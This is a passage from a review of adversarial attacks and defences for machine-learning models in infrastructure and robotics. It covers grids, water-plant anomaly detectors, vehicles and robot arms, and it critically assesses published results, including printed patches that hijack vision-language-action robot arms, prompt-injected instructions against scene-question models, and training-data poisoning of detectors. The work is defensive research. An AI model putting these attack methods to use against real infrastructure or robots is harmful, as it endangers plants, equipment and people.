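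A policy that is optimal without an attacker can perform badly under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with three states in which the attacker makes the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action every time, so it gets no reward. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores its observations.

They also prove that the loss from an attack is limited if the policy's choice of action changes little within B(s). This explains why cautious, smooth controllers should be harder to exploit, but the guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, the limit is below the largest possible loss only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

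The experiments include three simulated robots that learn to hop or walk. The attacker knows the full policy and can alter each normalised reading by up to 0.05 or 0.075. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes for a standard controller.

| Simulated robot | No attack | Random changes | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
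| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random changes to the robots' sensor readings barely reduced their reward, but changes chosen by an attacker removed about 80% of it. Feedback did not help the robots recover, because the attacker altered the readings at every step and a robot that has fallen over can't get back up. In a simple video game, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range turned a perfect score into the worst possible one.

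### Voltage control on a simulated grid

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, March 2026) applied the same kind of attack to infrastructure. The study simulated a standard 123-node distribution network with 20 added solar installations. Once an hour, a learned controller sets the inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The attacker knows the controller fully and can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal voltage.

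The table covers 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly decisions.

| Attack on the standard controller | Average reward per day | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Fast gradient sign method | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Projected gradient descent | −19.96 | 5,437 |

The one-step attack reduced the reward more, but projected gradient descent caused much worse voltage problems, with four to five voltage violations an hour. The two measures differ because the reward also includes power losses and the cost of operating equipment. Anyone assessing whether an attack is dangerous should therefore look at the physical limits first.

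The timing also differs from the lane example, where the car makes ten small corrections a second and its own motion smooths them out. Here, the voltage settles long before the next decision, so a bad setting can last for an hour.

The violations were mostly avoidable errors by the standard controller. A second controller, which Chung and Zhang trained on attacked readings, had no violations under either attack. Although the readings were wrong by twice the permitted deviation, enough reliable information must have remained for a controller to work well, perhaps because the attacker altered only the voltages and left the battery charge and previous equipment settings untouched.

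That controller was not strong, however. It broke the voltage limits 650 times without an attack, and it learned more slowly than the controllers trained on attacked readings. A better standard controller might have lost less. The study also doesn't show what the violations would do to real equipment, because the simulation counts voltages outside the limits, not failed transformers or damaged appliances.

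### Attacks that need several wrong decisions

Some kinds of harm require a sequence of errors. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, November 2026) studies this problem and describes a self-driving car as a set of states, such as lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking and stopped. The car relies on different models in different states, and some models are easier to fool than others.

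If the attacker tries to push the car into a particular next state, the probability that it goes there is

α + (1 − α)P₀,

where α is the chance that the attack on the current models works, and P₀ is the chance that the car would have entered that state anyway. The attacker then calculates which state to aim for at each step in order to reach the target soonest.

An attacker's best first step depends on how likely the later steps are to succeed. Suppose the attacker wants a car that is keeping its lane to stop, and the car stays in its current state whenever an attempt fails. The attacker could first make the car decelerate, with success rates of 50% for the first step and 10% for the second, which would take an average of 2 + 10 = 12 attempts. Going through parking instead, with rates of 30% and 40%, would take about six. The attacker should choose parking even though its first step is harder.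 A defender who tested only the models used for lane keeping would not discover that the parking route takes fewer attempts.

Choi and colleagues present their framework as work in progress and report no experiments. Nobody has yet measured α for a real system or shown that such a plan would work on a moving car. The framework also leaves out the car's surroundings, although a stop that is harmless in a car park can be dangerous on a motorway.

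### Small vehicles and robot arms on test rigs

Nguyen and colleagues attacked a small wheeled robot that follows a road at 1 to 2 metres per second using a single camera. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack in each run. They measured how far the steering command, on its own numerical scale, differed from its average in runs without an attack.

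| Attack | Steering deviation |
|---|---|
| Replacing the model's output | 0.72 |
| Projected gradient descent on the camera image | 0.42 |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the road | 0.27 |
| Delaying or dropping camera frames | below 0.1 |

Replacing the output was the most effective method and took almost no computing time. Most of these attacks assume that the intruder already has access to the vehicle's software, so this result supports Song and colleagues' argument that such an intruder has little reason to mislead the model. Projecting false lane lines is the exception, because it requires no access to the vehicle. It also shows that an attacker can change a model's observations by changing the scene, without changing the true course of the road.

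The figure for projected gradient descent is hard to interpret. The attack started from a random change of up to 1 in each normalised pixel value and then took ten steps of 0.01, so most of the alteration was random noise. It also slowed the on-board computer, cutting the frame rate by 68.5%. The steering error could have come from the noise, the delay or the attack itself.

Recent tests on robot arms show clearer effects. They target vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has some inside information about the model, observes only the beginning of a task, and then places one fixed patch in view. On a real arm, an 18-centimetre printed patch reduced the success rate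 from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls, with 50 attempts in each condition. The comparison runs had no patch, so part of the drop may come from having an unfamiliar object in view.

In simulation, the robot failed 73.8% of one set of short tasks and 86.6% of the longest ones under the same kind of attack. Wang, Han and colleagues explain that the robot could correct small deviations during the short, tightly constrained movements, but deviations accumulated in the long tasks. This fits the lane example, though duration can't be the only factor, because the robot failed 90.7% of another set of fairly short tasks. These rates include tasks the robot would have failed without the attack.

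In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a small ball with a specially designed surface to lower the average success of two models by 31.2% to 39.9% across 13 simulated tasks, and 81% to 82% of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot. Success fell to about 2% in more complex scenes. The attacker doesn't need to know the models' internals but must run them repeatedly in a simulator. Developing the surface took about a week on a powerful processor.

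*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a patch can control a robot. A real robot arm was placing a slice of bread in a basket when the researchers held a printed patch in front of its camera. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. In benchmark tests with physical patches, the attack succeeded every time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and 79.3% of the time without it.

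All three studies measured failed tasks. A robot that misses a pot or stands still hasn't hurt anyone, and stopping is often what a safety system would do. But the same loss of control could injure someone if the arm were heavier or holding something dangerous.

### Models that answer questions about physical scenes

Tests can compare much more when nothing has to move. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 models that answer questions about images, such as what a car will do next or whether a gripper has completed its task. It used 832 cases and 12 kinds of attack. Each attack was tried once per case and prepared without access to the model. The models answered 67.1% of the unaltered cases correctly.

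The published "attack success rate" is the share of wrong answers under attack, and it appears to include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. The last column of the table subtracts the models' 32.9% error rate without an attack.

| Attack | Wrong answers | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the text prompt | 64.8% | 31.9 points |
| Best attack using small image changes | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
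| Simple blend with a misleading image | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| Patches limited to local regions, for physical realism | 33.0% | 0.1 points |

The most effective attack requires control of the model's text input and does not change the image. Among the attacks on images, a crude blend had more than half the effect of the best optimised method.

Lou and colleagues find that models with higher accuracy without an attack tend to be less vulnerable, but this depends on how they measure vulnerability. The least accurate model's error rate rose from 40.4% without an attack to an average of 52.6% under attack, or about 12 points. The most accurate model's rose from 27.2% to about 45.4%, or about 18 points. It still gave fewer wrong answers under attack, but it lost more of its advantage than the published success rates suggest.

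Some versions of the models had tools to zoom in on parts of the image or estimate distances, but the tools worked on the same altered image and did not reliably help either. For one of these systems, the success rate of some attacks rose by up to 8 points because zooming in brought the misleading content back into view. All the models are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, and Lou and colleagues ran them with explicit reasoning switched off, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems.

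The realistic patches had almost no effect here, while printed patches stopped real robot arms from completing most of their tasks. This is probably because Wang, Han and colleagues designed their patches with information from the model they were attacking, whereas Lou and colleagues allowed only attacks prepared on other models. Under the same restriction, most stickers failed against the commercial cars. A manufacturer that relies on a publicly available model loses much of this protection, because an attacker can download the model and practise on it.

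## Whether models can be made robust at an acceptable cost

An operator who expects attacks can choose a model that withstands them, or harden the one already in use. Either choice may reduce accuracy on ordinary data, which make up nearly everything the model processes.

### Whether the most accurate detector is also robust

In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared 11 detectors on the SWaT water-treatment data. Each detector learns only from readings labelled as normal, so contaminating those readings changes what it will accept. The study contaminated them by adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal one, or adding slight random noise to some normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data, and the test data stayed clean.

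| Detector | What it compares a reading with | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of 30 readings in a row | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | The density of nearby training readings | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | The angles to nearby training readings | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
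| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal components (PCA) | The main linear patterns in the data | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | The usual range of each sensor | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Clusters | The nearest large cluster | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits of the data | 0.73 | 0.73 |
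| Robust covariance | A trimmed average of the data | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors with the highest clean scores had the five lowest scores after contamination, although the cluster method scored almost the same as the plain autoencoder. At their worst, the three methods that rely on nearby training readings did no better than a detector that raises an alarm on every reading, which would score about 0.22. Random noise had little effect on any detector.

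Choosing PCA over the LSTM autoencoder would lower F1 on clean data by 0.07 and raise it in the worst case by 0.33. The drop in clean F1 understates the drawback, because on clean data PCA misses 31% of attack readings and the LSTM autoencoder misses 20%. Contamination did not reduce the isolation forest's performance, but that model misses 42% of attack readings even on clean data.

The design of the test explains part of the collapse. SWaT records one reading per second, and its attacks last about 25 minutes on average. The study split the readings at random for every method except the LSTM autoencoder, so most attacks contributed readings to both the training pool and the test set. The nearest-neighbour method learned from a sample of 50,000 readings. If 1% of those came from attacks, the sample held an average of about 14 readings from each of the 36 attacks. The method measures the distance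 to the fifth-nearest reading, so it needs only five similar readings to classify an attack reading as normal. At 1% contamination, its F1 had already fallen from 0.85 to about 0.34. The LSTM autoencoder kept its data in order, but the attack readings added to its training data could come from its own test period.

The benchmark therefore measures what happens when records of the same attack have already entered the archive as normal data. This could happen because of poor labelling or because an intruder had already carried out the attack once unnoticed. The benchmark is less informative about attacks the plant has never experienced.

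Accurate models are not always fragile. The four relay detectors tested by Saber and colleagues ranked in the same order with and without an attack. PCA's stability may not generalize either. *ANTIDOTE*, a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues that the benchmark cites, showed that poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors in particular. The 2026 study did not tailor its poison to any specific detector.

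### Detectors that keep learning

Plants change over time, so engineers often retrain a detector on recent data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied whether an attacker could exploit this retraining to make an autoencoder detector accept a planned attack. The attacker knows the detector and its retraining schedule but controls only the sensors, so the plant's controller receives the same false values as the detector. Readings that trigger an alarm don't enter the next training set.

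The last condition forces the attacker to move slowly. Suppose a detector accepts any tank level within 1 centimetre of the level it expects, and new data make up a tenth of each training set. An attacker who reports a level 1 centimetre above the expected level raises the expected level by 0.1 centimetres per retraining. Hiding a gap of 30 centimetres would take about 290 retrainings, or more than five years if the operator retrains weekly.

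Kravchik and Shabtai could poison the detector only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, the detector resisted all ten relevant attacks, even though the attacker had full knowledge. They concluded that detectors of physical processes are more robust to poisoning than models for images or malware. That conclusion now looks too optimistic, because a year later Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that poisoning could also work on data from a real plant.

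The 2026 benchmark placed attack readings directly into the training data, whereas the 2020 attacker had to get past the detector first. Screening new data is therefore a useful defence that requires few resources, but its quality depends on the detector. If PCA screened the SWaT data, about 31% of the attack readings would pass into the next training set even if the attacker made no effort to evade detection.

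### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

A single sensor is enough to show the conflict. Let x be a quantity with average 0 and variance 1, and let the sensor report x plus random noise with variance 0.25. The estimator multiplies the reading by a number k. If an attacker shifts the sensor by b, the average squared error is

(1 − k)² + k²(0.25 + b²).

The first term is the error from giving the reading too little weight, and the second is the noise and false data that the estimator lets through.

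| k | Error with no attack | Error when the sensor is shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

With no attack, k = 0.8 is the best possible choice, because the sensor is usually right and the estimator should rely heavily on it. That reliance also makes a false reading more damaging. Setting k = 0 would make the estimator immune to attack, but also useless because it would ignore the sensor.

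Whether k = 0.5 is worthwhile depends on whether the operator wants to limit average error or the worst case. It gives a lower average error only if the attacker shifts the sensor more than about 29% of the time. If the attacker shifts it 1% of the time, the best k is 0.79, almost unchanged. But an operator who needs to keep the worst case below 0.6 has to accept the higher everyday error.

In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-Based Control* (2020), Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a class of control systems. They assume a linear system in which a learned model reads the state from a complex sensor such as a camera. A linear filter then estimates the state using noise statistics from limited training data. They call a filter robust if its error grows little when the real noise differs from those statistics. In the one-sensor example,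 the error grows by k² for each unit of extra noise variance, which is 0.64 at k = 0.8 and 0.25 at k = 0.5. A shift of b increases the error as much as extra noise of variance b², so the two problems are closely related, although the theorem covers mistaken noise statistics, not an attacker who searches for the worst input.

*Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee, Hassani and Matni, 2021) analyzes state estimation under attack, and *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), by the same four researchers, extends the analysis to controllers. Both papers assume known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and disturbances that are partly random and partly chosen to do the most harm within a limit. Under these assumptions, the size of the trade-off between performance and robustness depends on the physical system, including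 how well its sensors reveal its state.

Accuracy and robustness conflict for a fixed set of measurements, but better sensing can improve both. Averaging four sensors like the one above cuts the noise variance to 0.0625 and the best clean error to about 0.06. An attacker who shifts one of the four by 1 moves the average by only 0.25, which raises the error to about 0.11.

These theorems don't cover deep networks, and they compare only estimators or controllers that are already the best of their kind. A poorly trained model can have room to improve in both respects, as Chung and Zhang's standard voltage controller probably did.

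### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data with their correct labels. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it looks for the model parameters w that solve

minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + d), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which has to run again as the model changes.

Song and colleagues used a simpler version on their voltage-stability network. They generated 1,000 attacked cases once, by projected gradient descent, and retrained the network with them. Accuracy on unattacked cases fell from 99.5% to 98.6%, so errors rose from 5 to 14 per 1,000 cases. The retrained network stayed above 80% accuracy, their threshold for an effective defence, under every attack except DeepFool. The attacks it withstood included both universal attacks, which they consider the most credible. They computed the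 white-box attacks against the retrained network itself, so this was a fair test of the defence against an informed attacker.

Accuracy fell as low as 1.4% under DeepFool, the attack that succeeded, but that figure exaggerates the failure. DeepFool keeps enlarging its change to the input until the label flips, so it will nearly always succeed. A better measure would be how much larger the changes had to be after retraining.

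By a rough calculation, this training prevents more mistakes than it adds if an attacker gets into position more often than about once every three years. The calculation again assumes a grid with ten dangerous disturbances a year. If the extra 0.9% of errors fall evenly across all cases, the retrained network makes 0.09 more mistakes a year during disturbances. If the training raises accuracy under a universal attack from 50% to 80%, it prevents 0.3 mistakes per attempt. An operator who considers a missed instability under attack more harmful than an ordinary error would find the training worthwhile even if attacks were rarer.

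Two voltage-stability models from 2025 had high reported accuracy after adversarial training, but their tests were weaker. In *QSTAformer*, Li and colleagues report 99.91% accuracy on clean data and an average of 95.43% under three kinds of attack. They generated the attacked samples and mixed them with clean ones before dividing the data into training and test sets, so they tested the hardened model on further samples of attacks it had already learned from. An attacker who computed new changes against the hardened model might do much better.

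The robust score also depends on how they built the dataset. Of the 2,040 original simulations, 1,150 had no clear label, so a clustering algorithm assigned them labels. A generative network then expanded the set to 10,000 cases. Without these two steps, clean accuracy was 63.89% and robust accuracy 54.17%. With them, robust accuracy rose by 41 points, but clean accuracy also rose by 36, so the robust gain mainly reflects an easier or better-labelled task. The gap between the two scores shrank by only about five points.

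The other model has the same lead author. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, combine the fast gradient sign method with a simulated denial-of-service attack that sets parts of the data to zero. Their network, which takes the grid's layout into account, was 99.32% accurate on clean data. Under the combined attack, accuracy was 96.66% in the white-box setting and 94.13% in the black-box setting. These two figures come from separate training and test scenarios, and Li, Zhang and Li warn against comparing them directly, so they don't show that an attacker with less knowledge does more damage. The published tables include no undefended version of the network, so readers can't tell how much the defence improved accuracy under attack or whether it reduced accuracy on clean data.

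Random noise at about 3% of the signal's size reduced accuracy to 85.28%, a larger drop than either attack caused. If the hardened network was the one tested, it had learned to resist one pattern of change but was still sensitive to ordinary measurement error, which an operator would encounter far more often.

Efatinasab and colleagues depart from standard adversarial training to train GAN-Stability, the model in *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids*. They alter stable cases with the fast gradient sign method and label the results "unstable", so the model learns to treat tampering as a form of instability. Because the training data contain no real unstable cases, the model also learns from artificial ones, which a generator places at a set distance from the real stable cases.

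The extra training raised accuracy on unstable cases from 91.3% to 98.6% and lowered it on stable cases from 92.4% to 91.1%. The loss is small, but the false-alarm rate was already high. A model that checked a stable grid once a minute would raise about 128 false alarms a day, up from about 109. Conventional models trained on both stable and unstable cases from the same data exceed 99% accuracy, so most of the shortfall in accuracy comes from learning without unstable examples.

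Efatinasab and colleagues tested attackers who knew the finished model. The model labelled 95.7% to 100% of their inputs unstable, depending on the attack, but a model that raised many false alarms would also score well on this measure. The version without adversarial training already labelled 92.8% of them unstable. The attackers made only small changes to the inputs, at most about 0.14 seconds in a reaction time, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker willing to falsify more.

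### Cleaning the input

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and try to remove the attack from the data. Song and colleagues tested APE-GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. One turns attacked inputs into clean-looking ones, and the other learns to distinguish these from genuinely clean data. In use, the first network processes every input before it reaches the stability predictor.

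Cleaning worked against three of the four input-specific attacks when they targeted the original predictor, but it failed against both universal attacks. With 20 buses compromised, the fixed universal perturbation had almost no effect on the unprotected predictor but succeeded 49.5% of the time after cleaning, evidently because the cleaning network distorted inputs that the predictor could have handled by itself. Adding the cleaning network to the adversarially trained predictor also weakened that predictor against the same attack in some settings.

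None of these attackers knew about the cleaning network. Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who designed changes to survive it, and they considered how to design such changes an open problem. Experience with image models suggests that this test is essential. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the researchers fully broke six of those and partly broke the seventh.

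### Flagging inputs on which models disagree

Models trained differently will usually agree on an ordinary input, but an input designed to fool one of them may make the others disagree. Song and colleagues based a defence on this. In the version they recommend, 39 small networks each take the voltages at one bus as input and vote "stable" or "unstable". Each network also switches off a random fifth of its units every time it runs, which makes the votes more varied.

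The defence measures disagreement by the entropy of the vote,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where p is the share of "stable" votes. A unanimous vote gives 0, a vote of 36 to 3 gives 0.27, and a vote of 20 to 19 gives 0.69. If H exceeds a threshold, the system passes the case to a human expert. Otherwise the majority decides.

| Version | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed but outvoted | Total stopped |
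|---|---|---|---|
| 39 single-bus networks with random switching | 73.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| 39 single-bus networks without it | 89.6% | 10.3% | 99.9% |
| 40 full-size networks | 99.2% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| One full-size network with random switching | 11.2% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

These results allow up to 8% of clean cases to be flagged as well. The recommended version answered every unflagged clean case correctly and took less than a millisecond per prediction. The loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from flagged clean cases, which get no automatic answer.

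That drawback is more serious than it seems in this application because short-term voltage instability develops within seconds, too fast for an expert to study 39 voltage curves and decide. The operator would need a default action for flagged cases. If the default is to disconnect customers, up to 8% of ordinary disturbances could cause an unnecessary disconnection, and an attacker could cause more by creating disagreement. If the default is to wait, an attacker could use the flag to delay the response to a real instability.

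The attacker in these tests prepared the changes on a single substitute network, and the tests included only changes that fooled it. Nobody tested an attacker who knew about the vote. The design might make such an attack harder, but this needs an experiment to confirm. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags any vote with more than three dissenters, so an attacker would have to fool at least 36 of the 39 networks. Each network receives data from only one bus, so the attacker should need to control nearly every bus, compared with about half for the single network.

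### Building rules into the model

Some newer designs put physical rules inside the model instead of in a separate rule checker. For example, Islam, Kurban and colleagues tested physics-informed detectors that use these rules to evaluate incoming data.

An, Stankovic and Ma (2026), in *LOGIC-DIFF*, use rules to repair the data as well. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals behave over time. A rule might require a value to stay within a range for six hours, or one sensor to reach a certain level within a set time after another does.

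The method first finds a nearby version of the input that satisfies the rules. For example, if every reading must be at least 10, a reading of 7 becomes 10 and the others stay the same. A diffusion model, which learns to recover clean data from noisy data, then produces its own repair using the corrected version as a guide. The system blends the two versions in learned proportions, makes a forecast, and repairs the forecast in the same way.

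An and colleagues tested this mainly on hourly traffic and air-quality data from Los Angeles, using 24 hours of data to forecast the next six. The table gives the average squared forecast error.

| Defence | No attack | Gradient attack | Stronger attack that allows for randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Adversarial training | 0.172 | 0.226 | 0.291 |
| Cleaning by diffusion, without rules | 0.157 | 0.300 | 0.339 |
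| Averaging over random noise | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| LogiC-Diff | 0.155 | 0.197 | 0.238 |

LogiC-Diff had the lowest error under attack and barely raised the error on clean data, whereas adversarial training raised it by about 12%. Cleaning without rules barely helped, which is consistent with APE-GAN's poor results on voltages. The rules were most useful against crude but realistic interference. When an attacker replaced the second half of each input with older genuine readings, the error was 0.538 without a defence, 0.459 with adversarial training and 0.207 with LogiC-Diff. Against a false offset on the sensors, LogiC-Diff was only slightly better than adversarial training, with an error of 0.162 compared with 0.175.

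The tests, unlike most of the grid studies, also included attackers who knew the defence. One attacker adjusted the false data after every step so that they still satisfied the rules, and the error rose only from 0.197 to 0.201. The attack in the last column raised LogiC-Diff's error above its clean level by about twice as much as the ordinary gradient attack did, but LogiC-Diff still had the lowest error in the comparison.

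The attacker that obeyed the rules did so little extra harm partly because its total budget was small. Spread evenly over the 168 numbers in each input, the budget allowed each number to change by about 0.08 on the normalised scale. Attackers who evaded physical checks on grids could often make much larger changes, provided they were consistent. Neither test set came from a power grid or a water plant, and the second contained recordings of drone flights. Engineers would also have to supply good rules for each plant or extract them from data, and missing meters in water networks can leave few usable rules.

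### Formal guarantees

Testing a model against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Formal verification is meant to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the model's answer. A successful proof holds even against attackers who know everything about the model.

For a weighted sum, the proof takes one line. If the score is s and an attacker may change every reading by up to ε, the answer can't change as long as

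|s| > ε Σ |wᵢ|.

In the earlier example with 3,900 voltage samples, weights of 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.78. A case with a score of 0.9 is therefore safe from every such attack, while one with a score of 0.5 is not.

A neural network is harder because most of its units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum. A solver can represent each unit exactly by adding a variable b that is either 0 or 1. If z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y satisfies

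y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − b), y ≤ ub.

These conditions force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The solver then searches for an input within the permitted range that changes the network's answer. If it finds one, that input is an adversarial example. If it proves that none exists, the answer is certified.

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2021), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis brought this method to power systems, using test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses. Their networks predicted whether a grid would be secure if a component failed and whether it would be stable after a small disturbance. The method can also identify entire regions of operating conditions that a network classifies as safe.

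Verification doesn't change a model's accuracy, but it can only handle networks of limited size, because each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of combinations to check. Although solvers rule out many combinations early, the first layer alone of the voltage-stability network used by Song and colleagues produces about half a million values. An operator who wants exact proofs may have to use a smaller network, which could be less accurate.

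Randomised smoothing scales better and gives a weaker guarantee. It runs the model many times with random noise added to the input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer appears with probability p, no change with a total length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the total length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

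As the number of readings grows, the certified change to each one shrinks. Suppose a network gives the same answer 99% of the time with noise of 0.2 per unit. The certified length is 0.2 × 2.33 ≈ 0.47. An attacker who changes all 3,900 voltages equally reaches that length by changing each one by 0.0075 per unit, less than 1% of nominal voltage. Certifying changes of 0.02 would require noise of about 0.54 per unit, more than half the nominal voltage, and the network would have to stay accurate despite that noise. The limits in the attacks by Song and colleagues were ten times larger still.

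Both kinds of proof guarantee only that the answer stays the same. A certified answer can still be wrong, and for some false data, giving the same answer would be a mistake. In the earlier four-node example, an accurate predictor has to give different answers for reaction times of 7.2 and 8.5 seconds. No certificate can protect an operator from an attacker who reports 7.2 when the true value is 8.5, unless the predictor stops distinguishing the two times or receives another measurement that the attacker can't change.

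## Why so many studies left attacks out

Researchers often say that studies of machine-learning models in infrastructure have neglected attacks, but nobody seems to have counted how many of these studies test for them. The claim rests largely on statements in papers about attacks.

### Where the claim comes from

In *GAN-GRID*, Efatinasab and colleagues write that stability predictors are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, "an issue often overlooked in previous research". They cite only one source for this claim, a short survey by Hao and Tao (2022), *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models in smart grids*.

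The survey's abstract does not support the claim of neglect. Hao and Tao write there that research on adversarial machine learning "has attracted broad interest recently", and conclude that the threat to smart grids will last and needs continuous attention. They are describing interest in the field generally, so this doesn't show that power engineers were paying attention either. A survey of attacks and countermeasures is also a poor source for how many other studies ignore them. The survey does support the sentence's other claim, that the models are vulnerable, and Efatinasab and colleagues may have cited it only for that.

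Their review of earlier work lists more than a dozen studies that use machine learning to assess stability and describes the methods, but it doesn't record which of those studies tested an attack.

The 2023 review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* states in its introduction that the vulnerability of these models is "currently overlooked by researchers". Near the end, it states that attacks on them "have been widely studied" and that defences are the neglected subject. Both statements can be true if there is a specialised literature on attacks and a much larger literature on applications that takes little notice of it. The review gives no figures for either literature.

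In *Investigation of Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability in Smart Grids*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues also call attacks on solar forecasting "largely unexplored". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024) treats adversarial machine learning as an emerging threat. Such remarks should carry limited weight, because anyone who presents a new attack has a reason to call the subject neglected.

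### What researchers have counted

The best count comes from *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that lists 34 papers about attacks. Five appeared in 2019 and 2020, and 28 from 2021 to 2023. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the 2018 warning by Chen, Tan and Deka, but it shows that the subject was no longer obscure by about 2021. Five of the 34 papers appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid*, a journal that power engineers read.

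Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers that propose intrusion detectors for industrial systems, most of them based on machine learning. Of these papers, 130 were from 2021, while the Karlsruhe list contains nine attack papers from that year. The two surveys cover different fields, so the ratio is only a rough guide to scale. Lamberts and colleagues examined which datasets and metrics researchers used and whether researchers compared their detectors with others. They did not set out to count tests in which someone tries to evade the detector.

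Nobody has counted how many stability studies left attacks out, but the share would not be hard to estimate. Checking 100 studies chosen at random would give it to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Until somebody does this, it is safe to say that many studies left attacks out, and likely but unproven that most did.

The reasons domain studies left out attack tests are even less certain. Researchers have measured several conditions that could discourage such tests, including dependence on a few datasets, a shortage of shared code and low awareness among practitioners. But they have not shown that any of these caused the omission.

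### Datasets without an attacker

One simple explanation is the choice of data. The four-node grid dataset has 10,000 labelled cases, none involving an attacker, and the 39-bus dataset contains only short circuits. The obvious way to use either is to train a model on some of the cases and report its accuracy on the rest.

The attacks in water-plant datasets target the plant rather than the detectors, most of which didn't exist when researchers recorded the data. Erba and Tippenhauer therefore called for datasets with more complete attacks. A dataset's creators could easily add some of these, such as the constant readings that defeated three of the four detectors in that study. But they can't record an attack that follows a model's gradients before the model exists, so they would have to supply a program that attacks whatever model the user has trained.

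Lamberts and colleagues measured how much the field depends on a few sources of data. Of the 609 papers, 509 used a single dataset. Two datasets, SWaT and a set of recordings from a miniature gas pipeline, appeared in a fifth of the papers. An omission in a popular dataset can therefore affect many studies.

Still, the data can't fully explain the omission. A researcher who has trained a neural network and set aside test cases already has everything needed for a basic evasion attack. Running 50 steps of projected gradient descent on 2,000 test cases takes 100,000 gradient calculations, which would finish in under two minutes at a millisecond each.

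Real data are also scarce. Lamberts and colleagues note that operators rarely share recordings from their plants, and only a third of the papers used any public dataset. This explains why so many researchers rely on simulations and test rigs. It may also make an attack test seem premature to researchers who don't expect anyone to install their model soon. But they can run attacks just as well on simulated data.

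Researchers who want to include attacks also lack a standard benchmark for testing robustness. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models whose inputs are rows of numbers, like the four-node grid data. The studies used 61 datasets, and 32 of those appeared in only one study. Twelve of the 61 date from before 2010, including one from 1936.

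### The reward for higher accuracy

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 made up 59% of the metrics Lamberts and colleagues recorded. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of AI in power systems, similarly finds that studies still rely heavily on accuracy measured offline and on a limited range of simulated scenarios.

Comparing models by accuracy could discourage researchers from running attack tests. On the four-node grid, a new model can look like progress if it raises accuracy from 99.6% to 99.9%. An attack test adds a second score that may be far lower. If competing papers don't report that score, researchers who do may seem to have built a worse model.

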